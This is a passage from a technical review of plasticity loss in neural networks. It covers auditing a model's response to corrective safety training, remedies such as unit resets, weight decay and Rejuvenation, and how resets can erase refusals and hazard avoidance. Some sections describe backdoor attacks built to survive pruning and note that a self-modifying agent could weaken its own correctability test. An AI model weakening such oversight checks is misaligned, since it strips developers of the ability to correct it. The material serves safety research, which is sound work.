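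The second row of the table suggests that the weights could still change. The gain per unit of weight change fell by 23%, about twice as much as the gain itself, so the weights of the most heavily trained version apparently moved further but produced a smaller gain. This problem is different from units dying, and a count of inactive units might not have detected it.

One other measurement, the gap between test loss and training loss, nearly doubled, from 0.030 in the first version to 0.058 in the last. This gap is easy to compute and could be worth testing as a warning, but the spreads, of 0.034 and 0.037, were again larger than the difference between versions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin did not check whether runs with a larger gap also gained less from correction.

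### Forecasts from a model's weights

An experiment on toy games produced a more successful forecast. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a game with two moves. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own moves. Both then learned a new version of the game. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward.

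Before this second round of training, Schulz forecast the result from each copy's weights. The forecast used the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the model's outputs changes as each weight changes. For small weight changes,

new outputs ≈ old outputs + Jacobian × change in weights

With this approximation, Schulz could simulate the 32 training steps without changing the model. The simulation predicted that the advantage would be 3.1 to 5.4 points, depending on which moves the new game rewarded, and the actual range was 3.3 to 5.4. When Schulz swapped the two copies' Jacobians in the simulation, the predicted advantage switched to the other copy. Current performance would have been misleading for two of the four sets of moves, because the faster learners had started behind.

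The tangent kernel is also built from the Jacobian, so the result supports the idea that such measurements contain information about later learning. But Schulz did not reduce them to a single number such as a rank. The simulation used the new game's prompts and rewards, so simulating a correction would require the corrective examples in advance, as optimization readiness does. A game with four possible sequences of moves is also far easier to simulate than free-form conversation.

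The case most like a correction was a game that rewarded the reverse of the original moves. In a repeat with eight new starting checkpoints, the advantage in this game was only 0.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 1.8). All the copies had kept practising the reversed moves in another game, which may have left them little to learn. Still, the experiment offers little evidence that the method would predict how quickly a model unlearns a rule.

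Han and colleagues' study of weight decay came closer to safety training because it included a safety task. They found one promising predictor. Models whose features made a text's topic and sentiment easier to read tended to do better after fine-tuning. But they did not compare any internal measurement with the safety results.

A literature search found no study that measures structural metrics, such as dormant units, rank or curvature, at several checkpoints and tests whether they predict the response to corrective safety training. One may exist, but the studies closest to the question all lack part of it:

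| Study | Internal measurement | Test as a predictor of the response to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | "Toxic persona" feature | None; it detected misalignment |
| Epifano | None | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Gradient size and direction of weight changes | None; neither reliably matched behaviour at the time |
| Ji and colleagues | None | None; they compared model size and amount of pretraining |
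| Africa and Mani | None; they used the scores of answers | Scores mostly failed to predict the effect of consistency training, which is not a correction |
| Wang, Dorchen and Jin | None; they used the gap between test and training loss | None |
| Schulz | Jacobian | Successful for new toy games; uncertain for a reversed rule |
| Han and colleagues | Attention rank, weight size and readability of features | None for the safety task |

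By contrast, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tracked structural metrics over long training, but it tested how models learned a new language rather than how they responded to corrective training.

### Auditing a copy of the model

Until such a study exists, developers can measure correctability by trying to correct a copy. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose several versions of this audit, all with a fixed amount of corrective data or training. In practice it could work as follows:

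1. Copy the checkpoint, so that the audit cannot affect the model in use.
2. Choose a set of corrective examples and keep it the same for every audit, along with the number of steps and the learning rate.
3. Test the copy on held-out cases, including requests that differ in wording and subject from the corrective examples.
4. Train the copy on the corrective examples.
5. Repeat the tests. The change on the held-out cases measures how well the correction generalises, and tests of unrelated behaviour reveal any damage.
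6. Give the copy some more ordinary training, test it once more to see whether the correction has lasted, and then delete it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not include the sixth step, but the relapses in Rao and colleagues' study are a good reason to add it. It would also help to match the corrective examples to the length and style of the model's usual answers, since otherwise a change in style could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

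If a model has no known fault to correct, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest testing whether it can learn a new constraint instead. For a coding agent such as Composer, this could be a rule to ask before deleting a file. The developer could also cause a standard fault in the copy, such as emergent misalignment, and then repair it. However, a checkpoint that learns poorly might also pick up less of the fault and so appear easier to repair. The developer would therefore have to report how far the copy moved toward the fault and how far it moved back.

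An audit could take little compute, since Epifano's repair took only 107 steps. But one run per checkpoint would not be enough. Even with three runs for each kind of data, the 95% interval for the difference between corrections and ordinary chat ran from 6 to 19 percentage points. An audit on that scale would detect a severe loss of correctability but could easily miss a gradual loss from one release to the next.

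Developers could then use the results to decide whether to go ahead with an update. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a learnability floor, a minimum response to correction that the system has to keep. An update would have to pass two tests, one for usefulness and one for correctability. If a new version of Composer wrote better code but fell below the floor, Cursor would not release it. Nobody has established where the floor should be, and it would probably differ between kinds of fault. If an agent can modify itself, the test also has to be outside its control, or the agent could weaken it.

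Their other proposal is the plasticity reserve, capacity that ordinary training cannot use up. One form would be an adapter that stays unused until developers have a vetted correction to train into it. Epifano's experiments show that even a tiny adapter can change a model's behaviour on many subjects. But in those experiments the same adapter had caused the fault, and the rest of the network was healthy. An adapter receives no useful input if the units that feed it have died, and it cannot learn if later layers no longer pass gradients back. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore also propose repairing a system that falls below the floor, for example by giving some of its units fresh weights.

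## How resets and gentler remedies restore learning

If a checkpoint fell below the learnability floor, its developers would need to restore its ability to learn. Further training might not be enough. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent cannot escape some low-plasticity states. Researchers have tested remedies ranging from replacing every weight to changing only the step size.

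### Why more training may not help

In this theory, a trap is a region of weight space where the gradient never points out of the region. A dead unit creates a trap because its incoming weights get no gradient. Cloned units also create one. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights give the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical after every step and can do no more than one unit could. This holds for any data, so a new task does not separate them. It also holds under Adam if Adam's records of past gradients match for the two units.

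To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, widened it with exact copies of its units and continued training. The copies stayed identical under plain gradient descent but drifted apart when the researchers added random noise to the gradients. A single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the drift. A vision transformer also left its trap after a small disturbance but did not move far from it.

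Ordinary networks are more likely to be near a trap than exactly in one. An image classifier tends to end up with almost the same features for every image in a class, which makes many of its units near-duplicates. Gradient descent can separate near-duplicates, though perhaps slowly.

A remedy that prevents damage may not repair it. Normalisation helped keep units from freezing or duplicating one another, but it did not separate units that were already duplicates. This matters to a developer responding to an alarm, because most studies apply remedies from the start of training. Joudaki and colleagues did test one remedy later, after training a network by plain gradient descent on 2.5 million examples of a changing regression problem. During that training, the network's error rose and its feature rank fell. When they switched to continual backpropagation, which resets a few units at a time,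 both trends reversed.

### Resetting layers or whole networks

The most drastic remedy is to replace the weights of whole layers with new random ones. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on agents that store their past experience in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it.

The researchers first showed how badly early training can damage a reinforcement learning agent. They let a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated it 100,000 times on those steps before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later. Another agent performed poorly because it made nine updates per step. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new network, that network learned quickly, so the problem was in the old agent's weights,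 not its data.

The remedy is to reset some layers at regular intervals, clear the optimiser's records for them, and continue training from the same replay buffer. How many layers to reset depends on the agent:

| Agent | Part reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, playing Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, controlling simulated robots | All layers | 501 | 656 |
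| DrQ, controlling simulated robots from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Resets clearly improved scores for SPR and DrQ, but the 95% intervals for SAC with and without resets overlap. Resets also brought no major benefit on a running task that the agent learned reliably without them.

Performance dropped after each reset, but on the running task it returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps. This recovery depended on the replay buffer, and performance suffered badly when Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied it. A full reset is therefore practical only if developers keep data the network can relearn from and can wait until it has relearned before releasing it.

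### How a unit reset works

Resetting single units disturbs much less of the network. The usual method gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For inputs of 1 and 1, its weighted sum is 1, so it outputs 1 and adds 3 to the next unit's sum. A reset changes the incoming weights to 0.5 and 0.2 and the outgoing weight to 0. The unit now outputs 0.7 but adds nothing to the next unit's sum, which falls by 3. The reset would have left that sum unchanged only if the old unit had contributed nothing, for example because it was dead. Resetting a dead unit's incoming weights but leaving its outgoing weight at 3 would have raised the sum by 2.1.

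The fresh unit can still learn. The gradient for its outgoing weight is its output multiplied by the error signal from the next unit. With an error signal of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.07. The incoming weights get no gradient in the first step, because their gradient is multiplied by the outgoing weight, which is still 0. They get one from the second step on.

Sokar and colleagues note that ReDo, their method of resetting dormant units, leaves the network's output unchanged at a threshold of zero and changes it slightly at a small positive threshold. Even at zero, the output is only guaranteed to stay the same on the inputs used to measure activity, which may not include rare inputs that a specialised unit responds to.

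### Choosing which units to reset

ReDo checks all the layers at regular intervals and resets every unit whose dormancy score is at or below the threshold. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, uses a different score, called utility. After each step, it updates a running average:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

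The unit in the example would contribute 1 × 3 = 3 to this average before its reset. The algorithm skips units it has reset recently and, from the rest, resets a tiny fraction with the lowest utility. At the replacement rate used on the growing CIFAR-100 problem, 0.00001 per step, a layer of 500 units would have one unit reset about every 200 steps. These resets continue even if every unit is healthy.

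The formula assigns higher utility to units with larger outputs, but a tanh unit with a large output may be saturated. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, therefore redefined utility to favour less saturated tanh units.

Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, instead compare each unit with its own past. Their method records how often a unit normally fires (has an output above zero) and resets it after an improbably long silence. If a unit fires on a share p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent for a inputs in a row is

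(1 − p)ᵃ

With a threshold of one in a million, the method would reset a unit that normally fires on half of all inputs after 20 inputs in a row without firing, and a unit that normally fires on 1% after 1,375. A fixed limit of 100 inputs would be needlessly slow for the first unit. It would also often reset the second by mistake, since a healthy unit that fires on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of staying silent for 100 in a row. Farias and Jozefiak prove that their rule gives the best balance between errors and delay, assuming that delay does more harm for units that fire more often.

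The choice of which units to reset matters a great deal. When Sokar and colleagues reset random units or the most active ones, performance collapsed. ReDo, which chooses units by their dormancy scores, gave better results across 17 Atari games than either weight decay or periodic resets of a whole layer, in agents that took four times the usual number of gradient steps. But dormancy scores pick out the wrong units in BRO-net. ReDo failed to restore learning there, and Liu and colleagues got better results by choosing units with GraMa.

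Continual backpropagation kept its accuracy on the ImageNet sequence and eliminated the 5% loss on the growing CIFAR-100 problem. It also worked with every activation function that *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* tested on a slowly changing regression problem. For the simulated ant, Dohare and colleagues had to combine it with slight weight decay, because its performance otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

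### Changing all the weights a little

Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight but keeps part of what the network has learned. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) gives the formula as

new weights = λ × old weights + γ × fresh random weights

where λ and γ are between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, a weight of 2 combined with a fresh value of 0.3 becomes 1.03. Setting λ to 0 and γ to 1 would be a full reset.

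*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) introduced the method for cases where training data arrive in batches over time. Networks that continued from their old weights generalised worse than networks trained from scratch on all the data so far. Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network largely preserves the relative activity of its units but makes its predictions less confident. The loss on familiar examples therefore rises, and their gradients become similar in size to those from new examples. The method was originally a remedy for poor generalisation, whereas many later studies of plasticity measure only how well a network fits its training data.

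Weight decay shrinks the weights without adding noise. It kept performance improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, but in the ant experiment it made the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour. Decay alone also cannot revive a dead ReLU unit if the unit's inputs stay the same, because shrinking all its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of inputs) by the same factor leaves every negative sum negative.

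Farias and Jozefiak prove that a single unit can get stuck even though it starts out active. Suppose a ReLU unit has learned to output x when x is positive, and its new task is to output roughly −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. On positive inputs its output is too high, so training pushes it towards zero. On negative inputs the unit is off and gets no gradient, so it can't learn the correct outputs there. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent never does better on average than a unit that always outputs zero, with or without moderate weight decay. Under some further assumptions about the task, resetting the unit whenever its average output becomes too small solves the problem, because repeated resets eventually give it random weights that are a good starting point. In a full network, other units could take over the task, which may be why weight decay works much better in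 experiments than this proof suggests.

L2 Init pulls the weights back towards their initial values instead of towards zero. This could revive a dead unit, because the unit has no gradient to oppose the pull and was probably active when training began.

Load balancing, a method from Robine and colleagues, doesn't change the weights but shifts the point at which each unit switches on. After each batch, it adds 0.001 to the future sums of units that have been firing too rarely and subtracts 0.001 from those of units that have been firing too often. Adjusting the step size doesn't immediately change the weights or outputs. It worked well in the noise experiment by Baveja and colleagues, but a specially tuned version of Adam only partly prevented the decline in the simulated ant. In the Atari agents, a step size a quarter of the size helped less than ReDo did.

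### Resets compared with gentler methods

Farias and Jozefiak tested most of these methods on the same four problems. The table gives average accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks, with Adam as the optimiser. This accuracy mostly reflects trainability.

| Method | Rearranged digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64% | 11% | 15% | 58% |
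| Self-Normalized Resets | 88% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88% | 95% | 33% | 82% |
| ReDo | 85% | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 88% | 96% | 97% | 81% |
| Weight decay | 88% | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| L2 Init | 88% | 96% | 98% | 83% |

Self-Normalized Resets did best or tied for best on every problem, but weight decay is simpler and was never more than 5 points behind. The other two unit resets were less reliable. Continual backpropagation, shrink-and-perturb and L2 Init are also hard to tune. Raising their strength to ten times its best value could lower accuracy by at least 72 points, and a developer cannot find the best value by testing on tasks that have not arrived yet.

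Robine and colleagues tuned each method on the ImageNet sequence and then measured accuracy on new images. The plain network scored 79.0%, and ReDo raised this only to 81.7%. Weight decay alone gave 88.6%. Continual backpropagation gave 88.8%, the same as batch normalisation and weight decay together. Adding continual backpropagation to that combination raised accuracy by another half a percentage point, while adding ReDo made no measurable difference. Resets may therefore be almost unnecessary in a network that already has well-tuned batch normalisation and weight decay.

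With only normalisation and weight decay, accuracy on the growing CIFAR-100 problem ended at 74.4%, below the 76.6% from retraining from scratch at every stage. Continual backpropagation reached 76.7% and L2 Init 76.9%. Load balancing, which resets nothing, did best at 78.0%. Resets can also lower performance. When Robine and colleagues added continual backpropagation to an Atari agent that already had normalisation, its average score fell in four of six games, though some of these differences were small.

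Transformers are harder to repair by resetting units, because the attention layers have no units of this kind. Farias and Jozefiak trained a very small language model on text from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, shuffling the vocabulary for each of 500 tasks. Over the last 50 tasks, the average loss was 3.01 without a remedy and between 2.81 and 3.02 with the three unit-reset methods. Weight decay reduced it to 0.31. Applying the decay only to the attention weights reduced it to 0.11, and combining that with Self-Normalized Resets reduced it to 0.09. Without weight decay, the attention weights kept growing and attention narrowed to a few tokens.

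The same combination also did best in a vision transformer with 5.3 million weights, reaching 93% accuracy on the training images, compared with 66% for Self-Normalized Resets alone and 64% with no remedy. L2 Init reached 92% and ordinary weight decay 81%, although weight decay had done far better than L2 Init on the Shakespeare text. Shrink-and-perturb reached only 55%, worse than no remedy. Knowing only that a transformer has lost plasticity is therefore not enough to choose among the gentle methods, but these results are a good reason not to rely on unit resets alone.

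### Rejuvenation in language models

Rejuvenation is a remedy for much larger language models after the damage has occurred. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu and colleagues apply it once, between too much fine-tuning on examples and the reinforcement learning that follows:

1. Average the over-trained model with the original model it came from. If α is the share of the over-trained model, then new weights = α × over-trained weights + (1 − α) × original weights. The usual value of α is 0.5, which halves every change that fine-tuning made.
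2. Run both models on a set of sample answers and find the tokens where their confidence differs most.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much every unit in the over-trained model raises the score of that token, and select the top 1% of units.
4. Return the selected units' weights to their original values. Unlike the other unit resets, this one uses no random weights.

The table shows average scores for EvoLM-4B on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

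| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate fine-tuning | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| Too much fine-tuning | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Too much fine-tuning, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Rejuvenation nearly halved the model's score at first, so it is useful only if more training follows. After reinforcement learning, the final score was 2.6 points higher with rejuvenation than without it. This is a fairer comparison than the gain from reinforcement learning, which rose from 4.9 points to 12.1 mostly because the model started from a lower score.

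Averaging accounted for most of the improvement. Without the unit reset, the final score was 17.0. Resetting 1% of units per token raised it to 17.5, but resetting 0.5% gave 16.7 and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both worse than no unit reset. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests they used to report the results, so the half-point advantage may not carry over to other models.

The results on agent tasks are mixed. With Qwen3-8B, Rejuvenation raised the final score on the simulated shop task from 70.3 to 77.0, just below the moderately fine-tuned version's 78.3. On the airline task, it lowered the score from 19.9 to 17.5. Liu and colleagues write that Rejuvenation matched or beat the moderately fine-tuned version on both tasks, but their figures support this only for the airline task.

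Both steps require the original model. Developers of a continual learner could save an early checkpoint for this purpose, but averaging the current model with it would also halve every useful change since then. Liu and colleagues tested the method after a single round of fine-tuning, so we don't know how well it would work after hundreds of updates.

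## Whether resets preserve safety-relevant behaviour

Every reset discards something the network has learned. None of the methods for choosing what to discard takes into account how much harm losing a behaviour would cause. An assistant may almost never be asked for help with a nerve agent, but its response to that request matters far more than its response to a typical one. A reset could therefore erase the behaviour that developers most want to keep. Work by Ji and colleagues on elasticity suggests that safe behaviour may also be fragile before any reset.

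### Rare activity can look like disuse

The danger is easiest to see with ReDo, which resets units that have low dormancy scores:

1. Developers would normally compute the scores on ordinary inputs, such as recent training data.
2. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary data.
3. A unit that responds only to dangerous situations therefore has a low average, even if its responses are strong.
4. ReDo resets the unit, which erases its old contribution.
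5. Performance on ordinary inputs hardly changes, so ordinary tests do not reveal the loss.

Suppose a unit outputs 20 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, so its mean activity is 0.002. If the average for its layer is 1, its score is also 0.002, far below the thresholds of 0.025 and 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used for ReDo. To score above 0.1, it would have to output more than 1,000 whenever it was active.

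Even with a threshold of zero, ReDo keeps the unit only if the sample includes an input that activates it. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including no such input, and a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance. Over ten checks, each on a new sample of 10,000, the chance that ReDo resets the unit at least once rises to 99%.

Other ways of choosing which units to reset have similar problems. The utility score in continual backpropagation halves about every 69 steps while a unit is silent. Gradient-based scores don't help, because a silent ReLU unit gets no gradient. A rule that resets a unit only after an improbably long silence is safer. With a threshold of one in a million, it would reset this unit only after about 138,000 silent inputs, but it would still do so if the hazard stopped appearing.

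Hazards may stop appearing because the safe behaviour works. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game *Pong* without moving its paddle into a forbidden zone. Early in training, while a person was overseeing the agent, about one observation in 166 involved a forbidden action. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, about one in 100,000 did.

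The rare-activity argument is an inference, not an experimental result. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units without lowering an agent's game scores, but losing a response that the agent rarely needs would not show up in an average score.

The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied three backdoors, in which a particular pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else, a noise fooled a speech recogniser, and a sticky note fooled a traffic-sign detector. The researchers removed units from one layer of each network, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs, until accuracy on such inputs had dropped by about 4%. The attacks' success rates fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition,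 and from 98% to 35% for traffic-sign detection.

A useful behaviour with a rare trigger could disappear in the same way, because resetting a unit removes its old contribution as completely as pruning it does. However, Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's units before the attacks began to fail, because many of the least active units responded to neither kind of input. Resetting only a few units might therefore leave a rare behaviour intact.

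Rare behaviour can also depend on frequently active units. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that trained the backdoor into the units that ordinary inputs use, which defeated pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The attacker in that study could alter only the training data, and the network learned the trigger with units that also processed ordinary inputs. Pruning the least active units did not reliably remove the backdoor. Researchers would have to check in each network whether refusals or hazard avoidance depend on rarely active units.

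They could test this by including hazard examples in the measurement set:

1. Collect examples of many kinds of hazard and hold some back for testing.
2. Score every unit on ordinary inputs, then separately on each kind of hazard.
3. Make two copies of the checkpoint and reset units that are dormant on ordinary inputs. In one copy, spare those that respond to any hazard. In the other, spare the same number of dormant units, chosen at random.
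4. Test both copies on the held-out hazards, immediately and after retraining. Use a probe task to measure how much plasticity each has regained.

If the argument is right, the copy with randomly spared units will handle hazards worse. Each kind of hazard needs a separate score. If hazards made up 1% of a mixed measurement set, the unit in the example would score 0.2 by responding to all of them, but only 0.002 by responding to one kind in 100.

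### Agents that lose safe behaviour after a full reset

Resetting a whole agent removes its safe behaviour, at least until retraining restores it. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazardous area. Periodic resets slightly improved the agent's rewards, but unsafe behaviour during training rose sharply. After each reset, the agent could not identify which situations to avoid until it had retrained its safety critic, the network that predicts unsafe behaviour.

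To contain the damage, Kim and colleagues trained two agents with different starting weights and a shared store of experience, and reset them in turn. At each step, both agents propose an action, and the critic of the agent that has gone longer without a reset estimates the value of each proposal. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to

exp(β × value of the action ÷ larger of the two values)

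When β is 50 and two actions have values of 10 and 8, the system picks the worse one about once in 22,000 steps. With β at 0, it picks each action half the time. The printed formula divides by β instead of multiplying by it, which would contradict the experiments, where a large β prevented the collapses. For the safety tasks, Kim and colleagues also favoured actions with lower predicted costs.

In a task where a simulated humanoid had to run, a single agent's performance fell to its untrained level after every ordinary reset, while the paired agents' performance did not drop significantly. In the safety tasks, the paired agents earned more reward than a single agent with resets and committed far fewer safety violations during training.

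This is direct evidence that a full reset can make an agent unsafe while it retrains. It does not show that the loss is permanent, or that resetting a few units would have the same effect. Like other fully reset agents, the pair relearns from stored experience. Training on the safety tasks lasted 2 million steps, but the store held only 1 million. Such stores normally discard the oldest experience first, so by the time of a later reset, the store might no longer contain a hazard that the agents met only early in training.

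### Avoidance that fades as learning continues

Agents can also lose safe behaviour without a reset. In one version of the *Pong* experiment, Saunders and colleagues blocked the agent's forbidden moves at first, then stopped blocking them and relied on a large penalty for each one. The agent learned to avoid most of these moves but never stopped making them entirely.

To find out why, they recorded how often a trained agent attempted a forbidden move, with learning switched on and off:

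| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per game, learning on | Attempts per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. While it avoided the zone, it received no new examples of the penalty, so it had to enter the zone again to relearn it. A reset could make this worse if the agent then retrained only on recent data, which would contain hardly any forbidden moves.

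Developers could try to protect the weights that safe behaviour depends on. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this on simulated robots whose tasks or bodies changed during training. A four-legged ant and a two-legged cheetah had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining limbs, and a robot arm had to avoid tipping over a mug. The researchers started from elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for each weight:

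½ × λ × importance of the weight × (change in the weight since the earlier task)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a version meant to protect "safe" weights, they calculated each weight's importance from past actions and divided each action's contribution by 1 plus its safety cost.

| Method | Safety cost, cheetah | Safety cost, ant | Safety cost, arm | Success rate, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
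| No protection | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| Protecting important weights | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Protecting "safe" weights | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79% |
| Protecting important weights and penalising unsafe actions | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

Protecting "safe" weights did not make the robots reliably safe, perhaps because they had little safe behaviour to preserve. Their reward ignored the safety cost. In the running tasks, breaking the speed limit added a safety cost of 1 per step, so an unsafe step still counted half as much as a safe one. The result is therefore weaker evidence against protecting the weights of an agent that has already learned to be safe.

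Penalising unsafe actions worked much better, though the arm then failed at most of its tasks. Coursey and colleagues did not test the penalty without weight protection, so it is unclear how much the protection contributed. They also found that violations increased at the start of new tasks even when the safety rule had not changed. One agent designed for safe learning began tipping the mug more often when its task changed from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when it later returned to the button task.

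### Safety in language models that keep training

Like Rejuvenation, some other resets for language models return the weights to earlier values instead of random ones. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, devised one for reinforcement learning from human preferences. After every training step, it updates a moving average of the weights:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

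At regular intervals, the current weights take the values of the average, and the average takes the values of the original model.

In one test, one model translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the German, so the English could drift into nonsense. Ordinary training scored 33.2 for German and 29.6 for English. When the French-to-English model was frozen, the English score was 36.3. Training with Elastic Reset scored 32.9 for German and 36.3 for English. Its German score dipped after the first reset but recovered within 5,000 steps.

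These scores measure translation quality and do not show whether a model would still refuse dangerous requests. Whether a reset can restore a lost refusal also depends on the settings. With η at 0.99 and a reset after 23,000 steps, as in the translation test, the original model's share of the average is effectively zero. The average consists almost entirely of the last few hundred steps, so it could not restore a refusal the model had lost thousands of steps earlier. With η at 0.9999, the original model's share would still be about 10% after the same number of steps.

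Resetting a model to old weights is safe only if the old model was safe. If preference training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, resetting it to weights from before that training would remove the refusals, and rejuvenation carries the same risk.

Researchers have also reset the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that training penalises it for moving away from. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this was done in reasoning training partly because the penalty eventually outweighed the reward. Replacing the reference with a newer copy does not change the model's own weights, but it lets later training move the model further from its original behaviour, including its refusals.

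Other methods limit the damage from further training without resetting anything. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would interfere with behaviour worth keeping. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the remaining gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the loss on the protected behaviour almost unchanged.

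Sun and colleagues used the method to protect general abilities during safety training. A developer retraining a model after a reset could instead protect safety by using gradients from safety examples as the protected directions. The method could not protect safety from the reset itself, because a reset changes the weights without following a gradient. It could also hinder a correction that needs to move the weights in a protected direction.

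*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out the training examples that seem most likely to damage safety. The researchers discard examples with unusually high or low losses, measure the gradient from each remaining example, and train on the fifth of the batch closest to the median gradient size. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

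| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Protecting important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate adapters for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting examples by gradient size did best on all three models, although the results varied a lot between stages and runs, and it required 51% more computation. It may be a poor fit for corrective training because the filter might discard corrective examples, which would tend to have large gradients because they differ from the model's current behaviour. Developers would have to exempt vetted corrections.

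Of these studies, only the one by Kim and colleagues measured safety after a reset. The others suggest possible safeguards or show how safe behaviour can fade.

| Study | Reset tested | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, whole agents | Rewards and safety costs |
| Saunders and colleagues | No | Attempts at forbidden actions |
| Coursey and colleagues | No | Safety costs as tasks changed |
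| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Yes, to averaged weights | Reward and language drift |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Safety and general ability after safety training |
| Bach and colleagues | No | Responses to harmful requests during later training |

### Safeguards around a reset

Replaying safety data is the most direct way to restore behaviour that a reset has erased. Developers would mix examples of hazards and the right responses into the retraining data. If only one stored example in 10,000 were a hazard, a hazard would appear in about one of every 39 random batches of 256. Reserving 5% of each batch for hazards would put about 13 in every batch. Replay covers only the hazards for which developers have examples, and it can use a lot of memory. In the experiments by Coursey and colleagues, an agent with replay earned the lowest reward on the cheetah task, and replay ran out of memory on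 the other two tasks. Memory should be less of a problem for a language model's safety data, because a few thousand written examples take up little space.

Developers can prevent harm during retraining by resetting a copy and keeping the old version in service until the copy is ready. The paired agents offer similar protection because the system rarely chooses a newly reset agent's actions when they look worse than the other agent's. For a system such as Composer, the copy would at first have to learn from users' responses to the old version's work. Retraining may not restore every safe behaviour, so developers would still need to test the copy.

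Those tests should include hazards, because a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 ordinary ones. A model that passes all of 300 hazard tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 passes with no failures. Developers should run the same tests on the version from before the reset, and repeat them on the reset model after some ordinary training in case the safe behaviour fades again.

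Rollback to that earlier version takes little compute and restores its behaviour exactly. It also restores that version's poor plasticity and discards everything useful the network has learned since. It helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and it cannot undo harm the system has already caused.

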